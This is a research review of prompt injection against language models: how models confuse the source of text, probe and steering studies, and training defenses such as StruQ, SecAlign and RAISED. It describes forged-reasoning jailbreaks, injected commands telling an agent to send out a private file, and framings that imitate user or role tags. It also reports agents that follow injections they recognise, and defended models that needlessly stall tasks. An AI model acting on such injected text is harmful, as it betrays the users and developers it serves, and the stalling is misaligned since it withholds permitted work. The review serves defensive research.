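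Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model tested. With Google's safeguards outside the model switched off, the attackers succeeded in 13 percent of the scenarios with 150 queries and in 34 percent with their full budget. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash were far less robust, despite high scores on tests of general ability. Every model did worse when a more capable model ran the attack, so these rates may rise as attackers get better models.

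In all 100 scenarios the injection arrived in a tool result, where a model should expect text that it must not obey. The attacker did not have to hide where the text came from, and Gemini 4 Argon still followed the injected instructions in about a third of the scenarios.

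## How models recognize who is speaking, 2025 and 2026

A model may follow an injection in a correctly tagged tool result because it misidentifies the text as the user's. It may also correctly identify the text as coming from a tool and follow the instruction anyway. A clearer marker could help with the first failure but would do little about the second.

### Conflicting instructions

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well role tags resolve conflicts between instructions. They gave six models pairs of contradictory formatting instructions, such as "write at least ten sentences" and "write fewer than five sentences". One instruction was in the system message, which should take priority, and the other was in the user's message.

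When given only one instruction, the models followed it 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, the models' average rates of following the system message ranged from 10 to 46 percent. Otherwise, they followed the user's instruction or neither one. Telling GPT-4o to always follow the system instruction raised its rate from 47 to 64 percent with short prompts, but only from 36 to 41 percent with longer ones.

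Llama 70B didn't reliably make the right choice even when its answer mentioned the conflict. About a fifth of its answers did so, and of those, 38 percent followed the user's instruction and 31 percent followed the system's. The models tested are about two years old, and developers have since trained newer ones to rank instructions by source.

Training a model to rank system instructions above the user's can fail to teach it to distinguish the two sources. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of GPT-3.5 before and after such training, using a sentence that told the model to ignore a restriction. A model that tracks sources should reject this sentence from the user and accept it in the system message. The original model rejected it 100 percent of the time from the user and 74 percent of the time in the system message. After training, the rates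 were 99.8 and 99.2 percent, so the model had apparently learned to reject the sentence wherever it appeared.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on harmless examples to find out what it used instead of the tags. At first it relied on the type of task, and its answers stayed largely the same when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model began to rely on position, treating whatever came first as the instruction. In one test, putting a few harmless general sentences before the real instruction cut its accuracy from 100 percent to below 50 percent. Changing only the position numbers that track word order also made it fail, so the meaning of the added sentences was not the main problem.

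They also tried to make the role tags more distinctive by training the model's internal encoding of them. Of their experiments, this was the closest to using a better delimiter, and it hardly helped. On four collections of attacks, Llama resisted 90, 86, 33 and 33 percent after ordinary training, and 93, 89, 35 and 32 percent with the strengthened tags. Changing the position numbers of every token in the user's text raised resistance on the third collection to 62 percent, which suggests that a signal on every token works better than one at the boundary.

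### Reading a role from the model's internal state

Tests of behavior cannot show whether a model misidentified the source of a text or identified it correctly and ignored it. Ye and colleagues tried to tell these apart by examining the model's internals.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. This list is the token's hidden state, and it encodes what the model has computed about the token so far. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the hidden state by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. For a hidden state h and a role r, the probe calculates

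z_r = w_r · h + b_r,

where training sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r. It then turns the results for all the roles into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(z_r) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over every role s.

The probe is deliberately a simple weighted sum, so it can only pick up information that the hidden state already contains in a fairly direct form. A more powerful classifier might compute the role itself.

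Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe because tags and style go together. Text in user tags usually consists of questions and requests, so the probe might learn to recognize questions instead of tags. Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and made five versions of each passage, with the same words inside the tags of a different role: system, user, reasoning, answer or tool. They also made sure that the text's position didn't reveal its role, and they excluded the hidden states of the tags themselves. The probe could therefore succeed only by detecting how a tag changes the model's encoding of the text that follows it.

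Before using a probe, they checked that it worked on new web text and on real conversations with the correct tags.

### Style against tags

For their main demonstration, Ye and colleagues used a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran it through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the probe's average score for the role in which the model or user originally wrote the text:

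| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe's scores barely changed when the researchers removed the tags, even though it had learned only the effect of tags. When the researchers put the reasoning inside user tags, it still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when the two disagree. They call the result role confusion.

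One conversation is a small sample, and gpt-oss-20b is a convenient model for this experiment. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues note that it separates all the roles especially well, while a probe can find a distinct reasoning role in fewer of the other models. They therefore repeated the test on user messages, using 200 real conversations and four models. This time they put the text in tool tags, as in an indirect prompt injection:

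| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If tags alone determined the role, the score would have fallen to about zero.

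These scores don't prove that the model has lost the information in the tag. The role probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so a strong signal from style lowers the tool score even if the tag is still encoded elsewhere in the hidden state. Some of the user score may also be legitimate. A tool can return the transcript of a chat, and the model's hidden state should reflect which lines sound like a user. The case for role confusion therefore depends on whether the scores predict what the model does.

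The system role seems to depend more on position than on tags, which supports the finding by Wang, Jiang and colleagues. When Ye and colleagues placed gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens into a sequence, it scored about 5 percent as system text. Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100 percent.

They also used the ratio of system to user scores to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow in 160 of Geng and colleagues' prompts with conflicting instructions. The prediction scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting from prompt length scored 0.59.

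### From role scores to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues tested the link to behavior with two kinds of attack. The first adds text that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is acceptable. It usually makes sense for a model to rely on its own earlier reasoning, so it may act on a forged conclusion without checking it. On six OpenAI models, this attack raised the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to about 60 percent on average. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, so the attack's success probably didn't depend on the quality of the argument.

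The researchers then had another model reword the forged reasoning in ordinary language while keeping its argument. The average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's reasoning score fell from 79 to 29 percent. The original forgery had scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which scored 68 percent. Partial rewordings gave results in between, and larger drops in the reasoning score tended to come with larger drops in the success rate. Across 626 attempts with the original and reworded versions, the success rate rose from 9 percent in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90 percent in the group with the highest.

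Leading closed models now mostly resist this attack. According to Ye and colleagues, the models seem to have learned to distrust reasoning that looks odd but still don't identify its source correctly. They worry that a model trained this way may also distrust its real reasoning.

The second experiment used ordinary prompt injection. An agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. Ye and colleagues placed the same command in 212 different framings. Some explicitly labeled the text as coming from the user or from a tool, some copied the format of other models' role tags, and some contained no hint of a role. The probe scored only the command.

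In 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 percent in the group with the highest. Framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by user score. After controlling for the role a framing claimed, a user score 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

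This experiment is good evidence that the score tracks something relevant to prompt injection, because the researchers measured the score before the model wrote anything and used the same command in every trial. But they tested only that command, with ten web pages and one fairly small model. The 1,000 trials also reuse the 212 framings, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials would.

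### Whether role confusion is the cause

In 2026, the security tester Owain Mogford replicated the forged-reasoning experiment on gpt-oss-20b, and the main results came out in the same direction. Mogford pointed out that a score can predict an outcome without measuring its cause, just as a thermometer can show who is ill. Mogford then tried to change the model's internal state directly, without changing the text.

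Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. Steering them toward or away from "reasoning" changed the probe's score but had no clear effect on whether the model complied. Steering along a direction chosen specifically to affect compliance hardly worked either, so the test could not have shown whether role confusion causes compliance or is only a symptom.

Mogford next replaced the hidden states of the forged reasoning with those of its reworded version. This cut the attack's success rate from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size had the same effect.

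Two other findings made Mogford suspect that role confusion merely accompanies the real cause. About 95 percent of the difference between the hidden states of the original and reworded texts was outside the directions that the probe uses. Among texts in the same style, the reasoning score no longer predicted success. With only 16 harmful requests, this is weak evidence against role confusion as the cause, but it shows that rewording changes much more than the perceived role.

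One of the paper's authors, replying to Mogford, agreed that the probe's direction is probably not the one that controls the model's behavior. The group's steering results had looked good at first but were not robust. The author put more weight on the trials with the fixed command, in which the framing changed the user score and the success rate together. Whatever connects the two must therefore respond to both real tags and false claims about the source, and must affect compliance. The author thinks anything that fits this description is either the perceived role or part of it.

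That argument assumes that the framings influence the model only through the perceived role. The study's statistics leave some doubt about this, because among commands with the same user score, those that claimed to come from the user still succeeded more often. The claim may also have influenced the model in some other way, or the probe may measure the perceived role imperfectly.

Steering has since worked for injected commands, which Mogford did not test. Other researchers compared gpt-oss-20b's hidden states for the same command when the surrounding text attributed it to the user and to a tool. Adding the difference to the tool version's hidden states raised the attack's success rate from almost zero to nearly 80 percent, with 50 trials at each strength. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the rate to almost zero. This suggests that role confusion helps this kind of attack succeed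 and is not just a symptom, although the difference may include more than the perceived role and the evidence still comes from the same model.

### Attacks that the model recognizes

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested the connection on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted five methods for detecting injections from a model's internal state and ran them on 2,000 injections per model, separating those the model followed from those it didn't. The table shows results for three of the methods. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen injection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

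| What the method measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the text resembles a system message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| How far attention shifts to the injected text | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The first method is a version of the role probe. It detected successful injections better than failed ones on both models, as role confusion predicts, although the difference on Gemma was small. The second method measures how much the model draws on the user's request, compared with the injected text, just before it answers. It detected successful injections better than the first method did.

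This comparison may disadvantage the role probe, because Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to system text, while Ye and colleagues had measured resemblance to user text. Successful injections may also have differed from failed ones in length or wording.

The third method did worse on the injections that succeeded, perhaps because obvious injections are easy both to detect and to refuse. But a model can recognize an attack without resisting it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether an agent had just received an injection. Gupta and Tembey cite its results for 634 steps in which the probe correctly detected an injection received by the small model Qwen3-8B. In 47 percent of these steps, the model explicitly recognized the risk but did nothing to defend against it. In another 31 percent, it didn't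 mention the risk.

Misjudging who is speaking therefore cannot explain every successful injection. A model may detect that something is wrong and still follow the instruction, and in those cases a more visible marker would add little to what the model had already detected.

### From built-in tags to random markers

Ye and colleagues tested the role tags that models learn in training. They did not test random strings that a developer puts around an email, so applying their results to random markers requires an inference. It has four premises:

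1. A random marker works the way a role tag does, by influencing the model without forcing it to do anything.
2. A random marker separates texts no better than a built-in tag does. Models see role tags throughout their conversational training but have never seen a new random string before.
3. The marker leaves the style of the enclosed text unchanged, so the attacker still controls that style.
4. A model is more likely to obey text that it takes for the user's.

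If all four are true, an injection placed between two genuine markers can succeed by sounding like the user, and adding more random digits to the markers will not prevent it.

The first premise follows from how language models process text. The fourth has good support on gpt-oss-20b and some on other models. The third is true of delimiters but not of every kind of marking. Datamarking and base64 encoding change the text itself, which may remove some of the cues that make a command sound like the user's. This might explain why they worked better than delimiters in the original spotlighting tests.

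The second premise is the most doubtful, because developers explain their markers in the prompt. In the agent trials, all of the injected commands arrived in genuine tool tags, but those that were also described as tool output in the surrounding text had some of the lowest user scores. Evidently, a plain statement of where a text came from can affect the model when the built-in tag alone has not determined who the model takes the speaker to be. A developer's explanation might therefore have more effect than a role tag. This would fit the tests of Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, in which attack success depended heavily on the wording of the system prompt.

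The attacker can also make statements about the source and put them right next to the injected command. Random markers keep the attacker from reproducing the developer's exact string, but the agent trials suggest that the attacker doesn't need an exact copy. Some of the framings with the highest user scores used role tags from other companies' models, which made the command look more like a user's even though they were the wrong tags for gpt-oss-20b.

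Larger models may behave differently. The four models in the role-tag tests have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. A linear probe can also miss information that a model encodes in a more complicated way, so a model might distinguish sources better than its probe scores indicate.

Ye and colleagues propose using role probes to check whether a defense changes how a model represents roles, as Hines and colleagues guessed that spotlighting does. Comparing random and fixed markers this way could help show what the randomness contributes. If both lowered the probe's user score for an injected command equally, the randomness would contribute only protection against forgery.

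## Training models to respect their markers, 2024 to 2026

Protection against forgery would be much more useful if models followed their markers strictly, because producing the right marker would then be both necessary and sufficient for an attacker to take control. Explaining a marker in the prompt isn't enough to make models follow it strictly, so several groups have tried to train them to.

### A public marker that attackers cannot enter

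StruQ, a defense from 2024, combines a filter with training. Software puts the developer's instruction and the outside text into separate sections, each marked with reserved special tokens. Before doing so, it deletes anything in the outside text that would turn into one of these tokens, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the pieces around it into another. An attacker who knows the exact markers still cannot get one into the model's input, so randomizing them would add nothing.

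The training is meant to make the model respect the markers, which the filter doesn't do. StruQ left half of the training examples unchanged. In the rest, it added a second instruction to any outside text and kept the answer to the original instruction as the correct one. Half of the added instructions came after a fake answer with fake markers drawn from a large collection.

*StruQ* reports how well this works against forged markers that resemble the real ones to varying degrees. In each attack, the outside text contains a fake answer and then a new instruction:

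| Markers in the attack | Llama 7B, undefended | Llama 7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 96% | 0% |
| Capital letters | 92% | 0% |
| One hash mark instead of three | 91% | 1% |
| Typing error | 85% | 0% |
| Word of similar meaning | 61% | 0% |
| Unrelated markers | 29% | 0% |

*Attack success rates.*

On the undefended model, a rough copy of the marker works almost as well as an exact one, so keeping the exact marker secret would gain little. With StruQ, the model treats rough copies as ordinary text. The developers write that an exact copy would still work if the filter let it through, though they give no figure, so protecting the exact marker matters for this model.

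StruQ had little effect on ordinary performance. An automated judge preferred Llama's answers to those of a reference model 67.6 percent of the time with StruQ and 67.2 percent without it. For Mistral 7B, the figure fell from 80.0 to 78.7 percent with StruQ.

An attack does not have to involve the markers. Handwritten attacks of all kinds succeeded at most 2 percent of the time. The developers also ran two attack programs, TAP and GCG, directly on the trained models, which makes those tests adaptive. TAP's success rate fell from 97 to 9 percent on Llama and from 100 to 36 percent on Mistral. GCG still succeeded 58 percent of the time on Llama and 56 percent on Mistral, down from 97 and 99 percent.

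### Training against the wrong answer

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced StruQ's weakness to its training objective, which only makes the right answer more likely. A language model can give so many different answers that raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of another. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, which contains an injection. One answer, y₁, responds to the user's instruction, and the other, y₂, responds to the injection. The training minimizes

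L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the bracket grows to 50, the loss falls below 0.01. The model can get there by making y₁ more likely, y₂ less likely, or both.

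The developers tested SecAlign with three attack programs, including GCG, that had full access to the trained model. On Mistral 7B, the strongest succeeded 89 percent of the time without a defense, 27 percent with StruQ and 1 percent with SecAlign. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 97, 45 and 8 percent. Scores for ordinary answers did not fall. These results are impressive for an adaptive test, but the test was narrow because every injection asked for the same word, and an attack counted as a success only if the answer began with it.

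The protection was weaker on a larger model. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, and GCG still succeeded 54 percent of the time. Their improved version lowered this to 47 percent, and they write that prompt injection "is not solved".

### Boundary or shortcut

SecAlign also made the 70B model much worse as an agent. On AgentDojo, without any attack, the share of tasks it completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 percent. Meta-SecAlign found that because SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the outside text, the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after a system prompt full of instructions, and the model often gave an empty reply.

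They fixed this by putting about half of the injections at the beginning of the outside text. With the rest of the new training method unchanged, this raised task completion from 15.5 to 84.5 percent, while the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks rose only from 0 to 1.9 percent. Varying the position works by making it useless as a clue, not by keeping it secret, so the model has more reason to learn from the markers. Only Llama 3.3 rose above its original task completion, which was 59.8 percent, and three other models lost one or two percentage points.

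The new model seems to have learned more than a pair of positions. When the developers hid several injections inside news articles, none succeeded, compared with 53 percent on the original model. The new model also correctly reworded commands without carrying them out 79 percent of the time, up from 20 percent.

Varying the markers can make a model easier to attack. In one experiment, StruQ's developers replaced the real markers in some training examples with fake ones and trained the model to refuse those prompts. The best handwritten attack then succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent on the undefended model, and the model also refused some legitimate requests. A likely reason is that these examples contained no injections, so they trained the model to recognize valid markers but not to ignore an instruction placed between them.

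StruQ and SecAlign both vary the attacker's fake markers during training and keep the real ones fixed. Their results therefore don't show whether a model could learn to respect a random marker that changes with every request. Such a model would have to identify the real marker from each prompt.

### A signal on every token

Boundary markers do not change the tokens between them. A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The embedding is normally the same whoever wrote the token. Changing it according to the source would mark every token in a way that an attacker cannot reproduce by typing.

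*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this by addition. The software assigns each token one of four levels of authority, and the model adds a learned list of numbers for that level to the token's embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead. They split the embedding of every token in the outside text into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees, so that

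(a, b) becomes (−b, a).

The rotation is fixed, and the model learns to use it during ordinary training on instructions and answers, with no examples of attacks.

The ASIDE paper tests whether a model learns the boundary between trusted and outside text by placing the same kind of stray instruction on both sides. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the trusted section and ignores it in the outside text. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points on six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, compared with the same models trained with special marker tokens and an explanation in the prompt. Segment embeddings did not consistently improve the score. The signal they add is perfectly clear in the model's first layer but fades more in later layers than ASIDE's does.

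ASIDE also reduced the success of injections, though less dramatically:

| Fixed attacks | Marker tokens | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues' attacks, text | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Yi and colleagues' attacks, code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| StruQ's attacks, data like the training data | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| StruQ's attacks, other data | 45% | 51% | 36% |

*Average attack success rates for six models, calculated from the published results for each.*

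Qwen3 and Mistral account for most of the gain in the last row, and the other four models barely improved. But the rotation clearly has an effect, because injections succeeded almost twice as often when the researchers gave them the unrotated embeddings of trusted text. Ordinary performance was mostly about the same as with marker tokens.

Position numbers can carry a similar signal. Wang, Jiang and colleagues left a gap of 256 unused position numbers between the system message and the user's text for Gemma 2 9B. With the gap, the model resisted 92 percent of the attacks in one collection, up from 70 percent. Training the delimiters' embeddings raised the share only to 75 percent, which agrees with their results on Llama, where stronger role tags hardly helped.

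### Learned tokens for an unchanged model

Retraining a model changes it for everyone who uses it. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead keep the existing model unchanged and train only the embeddings of five new tokens, using StruQ's examples. A developer puts these tokens before the whole input when security matters and omits them otherwise.

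In the largest test of fixed attacks, an average of 0.24 percent of more than 31,000 cases succeeded against four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With access to the new embeddings, the GCG attack succeeded 49 percent of the time, down from 95 percent. Scores for ordinary answers barely changed on one test and fell by about one point on another. These tokens all come before the first instruction, so they don't mark a boundary. They work more like a very forceful warning, with embedding values about a hundred times as large as those of ordinary tokens.

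*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places four learned tokens at the beginning and end of the instruction and of the outside text. On Llama 3.1 8B, 3.4 percent of one set of fixed attacks succeeded with the tokens at these boundaries, compared with 33.8 percent when all four came at the front. This comparison exaggerates the value of the boundary, because the five DefensiveTokens also come at the front, and only 2.8 percent of the attacks succeeded with them.

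Zhao and colleagues also tested forged delimiters, which succeeded at most 0.48 percent of the time. However, they had used the same five forgery patterns in training, and they report no results for optimized attacks. On most tests, ordinary answers scored about as well with the defense as without it.

### When outside text may give directions

A model that ignores every instruction in outside text is safe from injections but often useless as an agent. Suppose a user asks an assistant to change a password, and the website displays an instruction to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. The assistant should fetch the code and enter it. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained with earlier defenses sometimes stopped at such a step and asked the user for the code, even when told to finish the task alone.

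RAISED, their defense from October 2026, trains a model to behave as if the injection were not there. A frozen copy of the model first invents tasks, many of which require following legitimate directions from a tool. It solves them and writes injections for the tool outputs. The copy being trained then sees the same history, sometimes with injections added, and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token. The training minimizes

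D(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)), summed over the possible tokens v,

where q is the frozen copy's distribution without the injection and p is the trained copy's. The sum is zero when the two are the same. Since the legitimate directions appear in both histories, the model has no reason to stop following them.

| Training of Gemma 4 12B | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
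|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 61.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign's method | 1.1% | 77.3% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 60.0% |

*Task completion is without attacks. AgentDyn includes outside text with directions that the agent should follow.*

At least on Gemma, RAISED matches the older method's security with much smaller drawbacks. On Nemotron 3 Nano, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 11.7 to 0.5 percent without reducing completion of ordinary tasks. All of these attacks were static. A low success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks is weak evidence of security, because Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96 percent of the time.

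### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

A developer can also take the decision away from the model. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that use tools, determines the sequence of actions from the user's request alone. As Dhouib and colleagues describe it, software outside the model then enforces rules about what the agent may do. An email could supply the new date of a meeting, for example, but could not add a step that forwards the user's inbox, however convincingly it imitated the user. The protection does not depend on the model reading a marker correctly. According to Chen, Wang and colleagues, the design noticeably reduces ordinary performance and covers only attacks that change an agent's sequence of actions. The model still has to resist an injection that only adds a false sentence to a summary, since that changes no action.
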